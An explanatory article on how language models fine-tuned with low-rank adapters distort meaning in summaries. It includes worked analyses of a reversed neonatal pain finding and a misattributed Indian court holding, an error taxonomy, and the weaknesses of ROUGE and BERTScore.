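# Changes of meaning in summaries and rewrites by language models fine-tuned with low-rank adapters

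## Low-rank adapters and what it means for a summary to keep its source's meaning

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, fits a large language model to a particular job by training a small set of added weights, called the adapter, while leaving the model's own weights unchanged. Developers use it for tasks such as summarising documents and putting medical research into plain language. The resulting text usually reads well, but it can assert something that the original does not, for example that a treatment fails when the trial found that it works, or that a court held what a lawyer only argued. Readers can easily miss such errors because finding them requires comparing the text with the original.

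### Training on pairs of texts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. It writes by picking one, appending it and repeating the process. Fine-tuning trains a model further on a narrower task after its general training. For summarising, each training example pairs a source, the text to condense, with a reference, a target summary usually written by a person. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021), the paper that introduced low-rank adapters, used a dataset of this kind called SAMSum, which has 14,732 training examples, each a staged chat conversation with a summary by a linguist.

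For each pair, the training program runs the source and the reference through the model and records the probability the model assigns to each reference token, given the source and the preceding reference tokens. It then adjusts the weights to raise those probabilities. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which gives the training the most freedom and produces a complete new model for every task. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, each new model took up about 350 gigabytes.

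### The adapter

Much of the computation inside a language model consists of multiplying a vector x by a weight matrix W₀. LoRA adds a correction to the result:

y = W₀x + (α/r)BAx

W₀ stays frozen during training, which changes only A and B, two thin matrices whose shared dimension r is the rank of the adapter. The constant α sets the strength of the correction. If x has 4,096 numbers and r is 8, A turns x into 8 numbers, B turns those into a new vector of 4,096, and the scaled result is added to the model's original output. Hu and colleagues start A with random values and B with zeros, so the correction is zero at first and the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. After training, a developer can add the scaled product of B and A to W₀, so that the adapter doesn't slow the model down in use, and can subtract it later to recover W₀.

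*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trained weights for one matrix as r(n_in + n_out), compared with n_in × n_out in the full matrix. With the sizes above, which the paper also uses, A and B each hold 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 weights, or 65,536 together. W₀ holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216, so the adapter has 0.39% as many weights as the matrix it modifies.

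The share of weights trained across a whole model depends on how many matrices get an adapter. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, which carry information between tokens. Later work favours adapting the other layers too. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, even rank-1 adapters on every weight matrix of an 8-billion-weight model have about 3 million weights in total.

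LoRA is a form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small share of a model's weights or a few added ones. QLoRA applies LoRA to a compressed model. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, stored the frozen weights at 4 bits each and trained 16-bit adapters on top, which cut the memory for fine-tuning a 65-billion-weight model from more than 780 gigabytes to under 48. Prompt tuning leaves the model's matrices unchanged and trains a few vectors placed before the input, where an instruction would go. These vectors need not match any real words. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, reported 20,480 trained weights for a five-vector prompt on an 11-billion-weight model.

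### Few trained weights, large effects

The 0.39% figure does not limit how far the model's behaviour can move. A low rank restricts the number of independent directions in which the correction can point, but not its size. The product BA is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so adding it can alter all 16.8 million entries of W₀, and the correction acts on every token that passes through.

Hu and colleagues compared the size of a LoRA update with that of the original weights in one attention matrix from the middle of GPT-3. Measured as the square root of the sum of squared entries, the rank-4 update had a size of 6.91 and the original matrix 61.95. In the directions that the update used, however, the original matrix had a size of only 0.32, so the update was about 21.5 times as large there. They interpret this as the adapter amplifying features that the model had already learned but made little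 use of. At rank 64, the factor was about 1.9. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) describes a related finding, that tuning with LoRA can give a matrix strong new directions that resemble none of its old ones, whereas full fine-tuning produced none.

In a more extreme case, from mathematics, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) shrank the adapter to 13 trained weights, 26 bytes in all, in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They report that a 7-billion-weight model went from 76% to 91% on a set of school-level word problems after reinforcement learning, in which the training signal is whether the answer is right. Training on worked solutions, which is closer to how people train summarisers, reached 83%. The size of the improvement is open to doubt, because the paper's results table lists a much higher starting score for that test, 88.2%, taken from another source. Even so, in the same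 table the average over six mathematics tests rises from 40.3 to 50.1 with those 13 weights. These tests don't measure summaries, but they show that a tiny adapter isn't necessarily harmless, and a shift in probability at a single word may be enough to turn a finding into its opposite.

### What semantic fidelity is

Semantic fidelity is the degree to which an output says only what its source supports and keeps the claims that matter. Much of the literature calls this faithfulness, but often uses the term to mean only that the source supports the output. Both parts of the definition are necessary, because a summary of a drug trial can accurately list the funders and hospitals and still be useless if it omits whether the drug worked.

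*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines support through entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The source supports an output sentence if it entails the sentence, and contradicts it if it entails the sentence's negation. The sentence is a fabrication if the source neither entails nor contradicts it and knowledge of the world does not fill the gap. In one of the paper's examples, a news item reports that José Aldo is about to defend his title for the eighth time, against Conor McGregor, but the summary calls it McGregor's eighth defence. This contradicts the source and is also a misattribution, which assigns a claim, finding or decision to the wrong person or body. A reversal asserts the opposite of what the source says.

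The definition can be applied more or less strictly. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs an automatic evaluator to pass a sentence only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it, and to fail it if in doubt. The looser annotation rules in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) allow a sentence to paraphrase, generalise, combine passages and drop details, as long as it keeps the original meaning. They also let a more specific term replace a broader one, which seems too lenient, since changing "a blood thinner" to "warfarin" adds a claim. Dropping details can add a claim too. For example, shortening "the drug helped patients under 50" to "the drug helped patients" extends the claim to older patients.

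A summary can be true without being faithful to its source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) discusses a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The article never gives the year of the election. One model's summary put it in 2016, which is correct but unfaithful, because nothing in the source supports it. In the paper's study of single-sentence news summaries, more than 90% of the additions from outside the article were wrong. Today's systems are far stronger than those of 2020, but a reader who has only the source still cannot tell which additions are correct. A faithful summary can also be false, because when the source is mistaken, the summary repeats the mistake.

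Maynez and colleagues would accept additions that are true and improve the summary, but they found no consensus among researchers. Ding and colleagues label the disputed cases "out-dependent", meaning that the sentence follows from the source only with outside knowledge. Their example is a summary in which Jack Nicklaus has won the Masters golf tournament six times, where the source mentions only that he collected six green jackets. About 9% of summary sentences across the models they tested were out-dependent, while about 6% of sentences from GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, were outright unfaithful. Two teams that treat outside knowledge differently could therefore report very different error rates for identical summaries.

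Fidelity also differs from similarity to a reference summary. In the news dataset that Maynez and colleagues studied, the references are the articles' opening sentences, written by the journalists, and these often contain true information that the rest of the article lacks. A model can therefore match a reference closely by adding information that isn't in the text it was given, while a completely faithful summary can share few words with the reference.

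*Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Medical Text Summarization* (Shernazarov, Svitsov and Shi, 2026) compares three ways of training models to write the abstracts of medical research articles. On the largest model, LoRA scored 43.52 on ROUGE-1, which measures the words an output shares with the reference, compared with 40.67 for full fine-tuning and 37.24 for prompt tuning. But the study cut every input off after 512 tokens, and the articles averaged about 3,100 words. The model therefore received less than a sixth of a typical article, while the reference abstract covered all of it. It could only guess at results that appeared only after the cutoff. ROUGE and BERTScore, the paper's other measure, score how closely the summaries resemble the abstracts, and neither tests whether the articles support what the summaries claim.

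### Why the training loss hardly registers a reversal

Training lowers a quantity called the loss. For a reference of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the source, yₜ is the reference token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it. The sum runs over all N positions, and, as *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) points out, each token has equal weight however much or little knowledge it carries.

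Suppose a 100-token reference includes the words "the drug does not reduce mortality". After "the drug does", a good model might give "not" a probability of 0.9. A bad one might give it 0.1 and put nearly all the rest on "reduce", so it would usually write the opposite of the finding. The loss on "not", using natural logarithms, is 0.11 for the good model and 2.30 for the bad one. If the loss on the other 99 tokens averages 1.0 for both models, the average over all 100 is 0.991 for the good model and 1.013 for the bad one. The bad model could match the good one by lowering its average loss on those other tokens to 0.978, a gain in fluency too small for any reader to notice.

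A difference in wording that keeps the meaning raises the loss just as much. If a model prefers "lower" and therefore gives "reduce" a probability of 0.1 where 0.9 was possible, the loss rises by the same 0.022.

The loss can still help a model learn negation. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the formula for the gradient, which determines how each training step adjusts the model. At every position, the gradient for a token is the probability the model gave that token, minus 1 if the token is the one in the reference. If the reference has "not" and the model gave it a probability of only 0.1, the correction at that position is strong, and such corrections add up over many examples. But the formula does not take into account that this position matters more than its neighbours. *VCORE* (2025) explains that weighting all positions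 equally gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient over all the text the training data represent, which makes it the natural default.

During this kind of training, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens of the reference, so the loss never scores a sentence that the model composed by itself. In one of the best-known results about LoRA, Thinking Machines found that it performs the same as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. For supervised training, they measured performance by loss because it gives cleaner curves than sampled outputs do. The result is useful evidence for choosing a training method, but it doesn't show whether two models with equal loss reverse findings equally often.

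### What summarising, simplifying and rewriting may change

A summary should rarely add information that is not in its source. It has to leave out most of the source, though, so an omission is an error only when it removes an important claim or changes the meaning of one that stays.

Preserving meaning is harder to define for simplification. In *Magical*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared three collections of biomedical texts that pair an expert version with one for lay readers. The lay version is shorter in the pairs from Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, and from the journal PLOS Genetics, but longer in those from the journal eLife. Some writers of lay versions cut the text to its core message, while others add background to explain the technical terms. Training on the longer kind rewards a model for adding material, and a strict checker would mark many of those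 additions as unsupported.

Ding and colleagues' definitions help distinguish rewording from adding content, because they treat knowledge of the language as part of reading the source. Replacing "hypertension" with "high blood pressure" adds nothing, but continuing with "which raises the risk of a stroke" adds a medical claim that the source may never have made. The publisher of a lay summary should decide whether to allow such additions before anyone counts errors.

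Rewriting, which here means changing a text's tone, style or layout at about the same length, allows the least change in meaning. It should keep every claim and add none. The danger is in changing small words that seem purely stylistic. An editor who asks for a more direct version of "the drug may reduce mortality" can easily get "the drug reduces mortality", which is shorter and clearer but drops the source's uncertainty.

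## Reading a summary against its source: a reversed clinical finding and a misattributed legal holding

Liao and colleagues checked two outputs of models tuned with LoRA against their sources. One, about blood tests on newborn babies, states that a pain treatment does not work, although its source reports that the treatment does. The other, about a land dispute in India, presents a lawyer's argument as a court's decision.

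Liao and colleagues use both examples to argue that Magical, their variant of LoRA, preserves meaning better. They picked the medical text at random from their test set but don't explain how they chose the legal one, and one example of each kind is too few to estimate an error rate. Both sources are public, so anyone can repeat the comparison. In the legal case, it reveals another mistake, in the output that Liao and colleagues prefer.

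### From single claims to a verdict

Before seeing the output, a reviewer should read the source and note the few claims that any summary of it has to keep. These are usually the main result, the people or cases it applies to, and how certain it is. This list helps because omissions are hard to notice in a fluent summary.

The reviewer then splits the output into single claims, each of which could be right or wrong on its own. "This review of six studies (478 babies)" contains two, the number of studies and the number of babies. Each claim must keep its conditions, its hedges and its speaker. Shortening "the High Court held that the article does not apply" to "the article does not apply" would drop the attribution, which is the part most likely to be wrong. The reviewer also replaces pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense by itself.

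The reviewer looks for the source passages relevant to each claim and copies them next to it. This takes time, but it stops people from approving a claim because it sounds familiar, and it lets a second reviewer check the work. A claim is supported if the passages entail it, contradicted if they entail its negation, and unsupported if they do neither. Automatic checkers use similar labels. If the claim reports what somebody found, argued or decided, the reviewer checks the speaker and the content separately.

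Errors also differ in the harm they can do, and three grades are enough for most purposes:

- Grade 0: the difference would mislead nobody about anything that matters to them.
- Grade 1: a reader would get a detail wrong, or understand it less exactly, but would still make the same decision.
- Grade 2: a reader who believed the claim could make a wrong decision or come away with the wrong main finding.

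Finally, the reviewer returns to the list of essential claims and marks any that the output lacks. Those omissions get a grade too.

### The sweet solution and the heel lance

Hospitals usually take blood from newborns for screening tests by heel lance, which means pricking the heel and squeezing out the blood. The alternative is venepuncture, in which a trained person draws the blood from a vein with a needle. Cochrane's *Venepuncture versus heel lance for blood sampling in term neonates*, a 2011 review of trials, compared how much the two methods hurt babies born at full term. Some of the babies received a sweet solution beforehand to ease the pain.

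The model's input consisted of the review's main results and conclusions. Its output was three sentences long, which split into five claims.

| Claim in the LoRA output | Source passage | Label | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The review covered six studies | "Six studies (n = 478) of variable quality were included" | Supported | None |
| The studies had 478 babies | The same passage | Supported | None |
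| Venepuncture is better than heel lance for term babies | Venepuncture "appears to be the method of choice" when a skilled person performs it | Unsupported without the condition | 1 |
| A sweet solution reduces the pain of venepuncture | The solution "further reduces the pain" | Supported | None |
| A sweet solution does not reduce the pain of heel lance | The same passage, and the pain scores with and without the solution | Contradicted (see below) | 2 |

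The third claim omits a condition that is easy to miss. The review favours venepuncture only when skilled staff perform it, and a ward without such staff could draw the wrong lesson from the shorter version. "Better" is also vague. The review's main finding was that venepuncture hurts less, which the LoRA output doesn't mention. The output also leaves out that venepuncture spares one baby in about three a repeat puncture. The review's human-written lay summary omits this too, so grade 1 seems enough for that omission.

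The fifth claim is the one that Liao and colleagues criticise, calling it a "notable semantic shift". The source may not contradict it outright, though it appears to. The review concludes that a sweet solution "further reduces the pain", but the sentence just before is about venepuncture, so a strict reader could take "the pain" to mean only the pain of venepuncture. The conclusion would then not cover the solution's effect on pain from heel lance, and the LoRA sentence would be unsupported rather than contradicted.

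### What a shrinking difference can show

The review's figures help settle the matter, but they are easy to misread. The trials used different pain scales, so the reviewers converted the results to standardised mean differences (SMDs). An SMD is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. Without the solution, the SMD was −0.76, meaning babies who had venepuncture scored about three quarters of a standard deviation lower for pain than babies who had a heel lance. With the solution, the SMD was −0.38, so the advantage of venepuncture was half as large.

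Both figures compare venepuncture with heel lance. Neither compares heel lance with the solution to heel lance without it, which is what the LoRA sentence is about. Let V₀ and H₀ be the average pain of venepuncture and heel lance without the solution, and V₁ and H₁ the same averages with it, all in standard deviations. The review gives

V₀ − H₀ = −0.76 and V₁ − H₁ = −0.38

and subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives

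H₁ − H₀ = (V₁ − V₀) − 0.38

The solution therefore reduced the pain of heel lance by 0.38 if it had no effect on the pain of venepuncture, and by more if it reduced that pain too. The pain of heel lance could have stayed the same only if the solution increased the pain of venepuncture by 0.38.

The two SMDs alone do not refute the LoRA sentence, because they do not rule out that odd possibility. But according to the output's preceding sentence, the solution reduces the pain of venepuncture. A treatment that helped only with venepuncture would have widened the gap between the methods, so if the gap narrowed, the two sentences cannot both be true.

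This argument assumes that scores varied about equally in both comparisons and that the babies were similar, which may be only roughly right. The estimates are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals (the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data) of −1.00 to −0.52 without the solution and −0.69 to −0.07 with it. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the interval for the narrowing is about −0.01 to 0.77, so chance could just about explain it. But even with no narrowing, the solution would have eased both procedures equally, and the output's two sentences would still conflict.

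One of the reviewed trials measured the effect directly. Eriksson (1999), in *Oral glucose and venepuncture reduce blood sampling pain in newborns*, randomly assigned 120 babies to four groups of 30. Each method was used with glucose in one group and without it in another. The trial scored pain on the Premature Infant Pain Profile, where a higher number means more pain.

| | Without glucose | With glucose | Fall |
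|---|---|---|---|
| Heel lance | 8.4 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Venepuncture | 6.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Gap | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

The gap shrank because heel lance became much less painful. Average crying time after a heel lance also fell from 57.3 to 12.9 seconds. Gradin (2004), a co-author of the trial, concluded in the doctoral thesis *Procedural pain reducing methods and pain assessment in newborns* that glucose reduces signs of pain from both procedures.

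Eriksson's abstract concludes that once babies have had glucose, the choice of method "has no impact on the pain symptoms". A careless summary could easily turn this comparison of two methods into a claim that glucose has no impact. The reviewer should therefore write down which two groups the source compares and check that the output compares the same two.

The most natural reading of the Cochrane conclusion covers both procedures, and the figures fit that reading. The LoRA sentence is therefore best labelled contradicted, and its type is reversal. A reviewer who insists on the narrow reading would label it unsupported and should note why. The sentence must be removed under either label.

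### Whether the sentence is true, and how much harm it could do

Later reviews directly examined whether sucrose reduces pain. Cochrane's *Sucrose for analgesia (pain relief) in newborn infants undergoing heel lance*, published in 2023, covers 55 trials with 6,273 babies and concludes that sucrose probably reduces the pain of a heel lance, by 1.74 points on Eriksson's scale 30 seconds after the prick. *Pain Management During Neonatal Blood Sampling*, an overview of such reviews, reports that sucrose probably also reduces the pain of venepuncture, with a standardised mean difference of −0.82.

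The LoRA sentence is therefore false as well as unfaithful. A fidelity check doesn't require this outside evidence, but the evidence helps in grading the harm. Heel lance is the standard method in hospitals worldwide. A nurse or parent who believed the summary might withhold the sugar in the situation where most babies would benefit from it.

### The other two lay summaries

Magical's output for the same source does better. It reports that a sweet solution eased the pain of both methods, and that venepuncture was "still less painful than heel lance". A narrow reading of the Cochrane conclusion would not support the first claim, at least for heel lance. A reviewer must apply the same reading of the source to every output, since switching between readings would favour one system over another.

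Magical also explains venepuncture as taking blood from a vein, which defines the word without adding a claim. It makes a smaller error at the end, where it reports as a separate finding that venepuncture "by a skilled person" is less painful. In the source, skill is a condition of the recommendation.

The human reference also includes evidence that is missing from the text the model received. It lists mothers' ratings of their babies' pain, but the model's input doesn't mention mothers. Shah and Ohlsson (1999), who wrote the original review under the same title, describe these ratings in their 2007 update, where they come from a single trial of 27 babies.

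### When the source changes

Cochrane's 2026 update of the review, *Is using a needle (venepuncture) better than using a device (heel lance)*, covers eight studies and 826 babies and is more cautious. It concludes that venepuncture probably hurts less than heel lance when babies get no sweet solution, but only that it "may" hurt less when they do, because that evidence is of low certainty. The new conclusions omit the earlier statement that a sweet solution further reduces the pain, although the introduction for lay readers notes that giving sugar beforehand helps reduce it.

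"Six studies (478 babies)" therefore matches the text the model summarised, but it no longer describes the review accurately. Anyone building a test set should store the exact version of each source, since a link may lead to a different text a year later.

The updated page is also inconsistent. Its first key message is that venepuncture may be less painful with or without sugar water, but its second is that nobody knows which procedure is more painful when babies get sugar. The "Main results" section still describes the six older studies. A model could follow one of these passages and contradict another, in which case the reviewer should record a conflict in the source, not an error in the summary.

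### Who decided what in the temple case

The legal output summarises *Srinivasa Reddiar And Others vs N. Ramaswamy Reddiar And Another*, a Supreme Court of India judgment written by Chief Justice Gajendragadkar (1965). The case concerned village farmland in southern India, which several people had bought over the years. In 1951 an official appointed three trustees for a local temple, and they claimed that the temple owned the land. The buyers sued in 1954 for a declaration that it was theirs.

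Much depended on article 134-B of the Limitation Act, in force since 1929. It gives the manager of a Hindu religious endowment 12 years to sue for property that an earlier manager transferred for payment. The 12 years begin when that earlier manager dies, resigns or loses the post, not at the sale, so under this article a sale can remain open to challenge for decades.

Four courts ruled on the dispute.

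| Court | Who won | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Trial court, 1955 | The buyers | The land was a personal grant and never belonged to a temple |
| Lower appellate court, 1957 | The buyers | Nobody had proved that the temple existed, and the buyers had gained title through long possession |
| Madras High Court, 1959 | Each side in part | The land belonged to the temple, and article 134-B governed the suit. It covered three sales, from 1917 and 1926, but not a sale from 1914 or the auction sales of 1927 |
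| Supreme Court, 1965 | The buyers | Article 134-B applied to the three sales, but the temple's 12 years had run out |

The High Court left out the 1914 sale because its buyers had gained title before the article took effect. It left out the auctions because the article does not cover such sales. The buyers lost on the other three sales because the seller was still alive, which the High Court took to mean that they could not yet rely on the passage of time.

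In the Supreme Court, the buyers' lawyer, T. V. R. Tatachari, first argued that article 134-B did not apply. The sellers had sold the land as their own property and not as managers of a temple, so he argued that a different article governed the sales and that time had started to run at each sale. The judges disagreed and held that the temple's side had to prove only that the land belonged to the endowment, that a previous manager had transferred it, and that the buyer had paid for it. Whether the seller had claimed to own the land did not matter.

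Tatachari's second argument succeeded. The seller had left the village, and other people had run the temple for more than 25 years. The judges concluded that the seller had lost the post long ago and that the 12 years had passed before the trustees took office. They restored the buyers' complete victory.

### The LoRA output

According to the LoRA summary, the High Court ruled that "article 134 B does not apply to the present case". These words come almost unchanged from the judgment, but there they follow a statement that the judges must "reject the ingenious argument urged before us by Mr. Tatachari". The summary omits this rejection and presents the lawyer's argument as the court's ruling.

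The sentence wrongly attributes Tatachari's position to the High Court. It also reverses the High Court's decision, which was that article 134-B governed the suit. A reviewer can find both errors by checking the speaker and the content separately, but one who only searched the judgment for the phrase would find it and might accept the sentence.

A narrower sentence would have been correct, because the High Court did hold that article 134-B did not apply to the 1914 sale or the auction sales. The judgment also quotes a ruling of the Privy Council, formerly the highest court of appeal for India, that the article does not cover sales ordered by a court. The High Court, the Privy Council and Tatachari thus all deny that the article applies, but each is discussing different transactions. Only Tatachari denies that it applies to the three sales that were before the Supreme Court.

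### The output that the paper prefers

Liao and colleagues correctly identify the LoRA sentence as Tatachari's argument. They add that the High Court in fact found that "all the ingredients" of article 134-B, meaning the conditions in its first column, were present. They praise Magical's summary, which contains the same claim, for preserving the meaning.

The judgment doesn't support this. The passage about the ingredients is the Supreme Court's own reasoning. It begins "On the findings recorded by the High Court, it is clear", and then draws a conclusion from those findings. Even the short extract in the paper is enough to show whose reasoning it is, because its opening lines describe an appeal from the Madras High Court and the argument was "urged before us", which can only mean the judges hearing the appeal. Magical's sentence therefore also misattributes the higher court's reasoning to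 a lower court.

Magical's error is much milder than LoRA's because its sentence, unlike LoRA's, gives roughly the right idea of the law. The High Court found that the land belonged to the temple and that the article covered the three sales, and it could hardly have done so unless it thought the ingredients were present.

A lawyer would still object. In its answer to Tatachari, the Supreme Court ruled that a seller's claims of ownership are irrelevant, and nothing in the judgment suggests that the High Court ruled the same way. Citing the High Court would also mean citing a decision that the Supreme Court partly set aside.

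Both printed summaries have gaps marked by ellipses, so the paper does not show whether either model reported the outcome. The outcome is essential here because a reader who learns only that article 134-B applied would probably assume that the temple won.

The confusion is common in legal text. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an assessment of commercial AI tools for legal research, found that they sometimes misstated what a court had held, mistook litigants' arguments for statements by the court, and mixed up different levels of court. LoRA's sentence makes all three errors, and Magical's makes the last. The tools write answers from documents they look up rather than condensing one judgment, and both AI and the products have improved since. But the finding suggests that such errors can occur without an adapter.

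A judgment reports many people's views in similar language, and the verbs that tell them apart, such as "contends", "observed" and "held", can be far from the words they apply to. Before reading a summary of a judgment, a reviewer should list the speakers and what each wanted or decided. With the table of the four courts above, plus a line for each side's lawyer, a reviewer would have found both errors within a minute.

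### A short list of error types

Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, sorted errors in simplified sentences into three kinds. An insertion adds information, a deletion removes it, and a substitution changes it. These cover nearly everything that can go wrong, but they are too broad for this section's purpose. Substitution includes both flat contradictions and much milder changes, and misattribution has no category of its own. Anyone repairing a system needs to distinguish these errors, because a model that gets numbers wrong and one that attributes holdings to the wrong court need different fixes.

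Six types keep the errors in the two cases apart.

| Type | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Does the output assert the opposite of the source? | A sweet solution does not reduce the pain of heel lance |
| Misattribution | Does a claim, finding or decision belong to someone else? | The High Court held what Tatachari argued |
| Wrong entity or number | Does a name, date, place or amount differ? | A shelter with 100 cats and 200 dogs has 200 of each |
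| Lost condition or uncertainty | Is the claim broader or more certain than in the source? | Venepuncture is better, whoever performs it |
| Unsupported addition | Is there a claim for which the source has no basis? | Mothers' ratings, in the human reference |
| Harmful omission | Is an essential claim missing, or does a gap mislead? | Article 134-B applied, with no mention that the buyers won |

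Devaraj and colleagues invented the shelter example. Their real examples show that types of error can be hard to tell apart. In one, the original sentence comes from a licence and allows people to add a short cover text "in the Modified Version" of a document. The simplified sentence drops those four words, so it appears to allow the addition in the unmodified version too, which the original implicitly forbids. Devaraj and colleagues count this as a deletion, but "lost condition", from the list above, describes the error better.

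A model can also make a text less certain than its source. In a medical example, the original reported "no difference in operating time or perioperative complication rates", and a model replaced this result with a statement that there was not enough evidence to tell. Devaraj and colleagues call this an insertion. It fits best under the fourth type, provided that reviewers read that type as covering any change in the certainty of a claim.

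Some claims contain two types of error. The LoRA sentence about the High Court is both a misattribution and a reversal. The record should list both, since each may need its own remedy, but the sentence should count as one faulty claim in an error rate.

### Why harm needs a grade of its own

Devaraj and colleagues also graded the severity of changes: 0 for no change or a trivial one, 1 for a real change that preserves the main idea, 2 for a change that loses the main idea, and −1 for gibberish. The harm grades here use the same numbers but measure the effect on the reader's decision, because a change's harm often doesn't match its effect on the main idea. For example, changing a dose from 5 to 50 milligrams in a side remark could kill someone, even though it leaves the article's main idea intact.

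Conversely, an error can be rated 2 but seem unlikely to harm anyone. One news sentence in the study quotes a creative director on the cost of making sausages and mentions in passing that the director's company is working on projects in Asia. The simplified version keeps only the projects, so it is rated 2 for losing the main idea.

In the study's human-written references from Newsela, a collection of news stories that professionals rewrote for different reading levels, 42.9% of the sentence pairs in the test set had a deletion that lost the main idea, and 11.1% had an insertion that did. These pairs came from the simplest reading level, where editors are expected to cut heavily. A program had also matched the sentences, so some of the missing information may be in a neighbouring sentence. In Wikilarge, which pairs ordinary Wikipedia with its simplified edition, the figures were 3.5% and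 0.3%. Devaraj and colleagues point out that their "errors" include changes that would be acceptable in some simplification systems, so counting every one as a failure would wrongly fault much competent editing.

Reviewers will not always agree on a grade. In the study, three paid workers who had passed a qualifying test labelled each pair. At least two chose the same grade for 95% to 96% of pairs, but agreement was easy because most pairs had no error of a given kind. When a majority did see an error, a majority also agreed on its grade in 92% of cases for deletions, 77% for insertions and 74% for substitutions.

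Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.64 for deletions, 0.43 for insertions and 0.20 for substitutions. Devaraj and colleagues suspect that the substitution figure is so low because nearly all the substitution labels were 0. Even so, reversals count as substitutions, so it would be unwise to have only one reviewer check for them.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from reviewers picturing different readers. Magical's confusion of two courts is a grade 1 error for somebody curious about Indian land law, because the law itself is still correct, but a grade 2 error in a database that lawyers cite from. Whoever commissions the review should therefore name the intended reader in the instructions and include a few graded claims from the same field.

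## Word overlap and embedding similarity, and the errors they miss

Grading claims by hand takes a reviewer minutes per summary, so developers usually judge an adapter with automatic scores that compare each output with a reference. Older scores count shared words, and newer ones compare embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words in context. A sentence that reverses the source's meaning can score well on both because it often differs from a correct sentence by only a word or two.

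### Counting shared words

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced a family of scores based on the n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that a summary shares with one written by a person. If an output and a reference have m n-grams in common, then

precision P = m / (n-grams in the output)

recall R = m / (n-grams in the reference)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 simplifies to 2m divided by the total number of n-grams in the two texts. ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses pairs of neighbouring words. For ROUGE-L, m is the length of the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

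BLEU comes from machine translation. It combines the precisions p₁ to p₄ for runs of one to four words:

BLEU = BP × (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^(1/4)

BP is a brevity penalty, which stops a system from getting high precision by writing very little. It equals 1 if the output is longer than the reference, and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the reference length and c is the output length. Developers normally add up the counts over a whole test set before computing BLEU, but the formula also works for one sentence.

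### A reversal and a paraphrase

If the reference is "The use of a sweet tasting solution reduces the pain associated with heel lance", changing "reduces" to "does not reduce" reverses its meaning, as in the newborn example.

| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "does not reduce" in place of "reduces" | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| "does indeed reduce" in place of "reduces" | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
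| "Giving babies sugar water first makes a heel prick hurt less" | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |

The reference has 14 words and the reversal has 16. They share 13, so the reversal's ROUGE-1 score is 26/30. The reference has 13 pairs of adjacent words and the reversal has 15. They share 11, so the reversal's ROUGE-2 score is 22/28. The faithful paraphrase shares only "a" and "heel" with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is 4/25.

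The second row shows the weakness of these scores most clearly. Neither "not" nor "indeed" appears in the reference, so both lower the score by the same amount, although "not" reverses the finding and "indeed" confirms it. Many programs also offer stemming, which trims words to a common root. With stemming, "reduce" matches "reduces" and the reversal's ROUGE-1 rises to 0.93.

Swapping two roles in a sentence can leave its ROUGE-1 score unchanged. "Heel lance hurts more than venepuncture" and "Venepuncture hurts more than heel lance" contain the same words, so ROUGE-1 is 1. ROUGE-2 falls to 0.6 and ROUGE-L to 0.5, but the drop is smaller when the swapped phrases are long, because the words inside each phrase keep their neighbours.

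Comparing the output with the source instead of a reference wouldn't solve the problem. In the temple case, the wrong sentence in the LoRA output came almost word for word from the judgment.

### BERTScore

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to recognise paraphrases. They point out that with the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

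BERTScore uses a language model such as BERT to compute an embedding for every token. The embedding depends on the surrounding text, so "lance" gets different numbers in an article about blood tests than in one about knights. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if both point in the same direction. For a reference with k tokens xᵢ and an output with l tokens yⱼ:

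R = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/l) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F = 2PR / (P + R)

Recall pairs each reference token with the most similar token in the output and averages the similarities. Precision does the same for each output token, matching it against the reference. Raw scores tend to fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues suggest rescaling them to (score − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score for a million pairs of unrelated sentences. Rescaling makes the numbers easier to read but doesn't change which output ranks higher.

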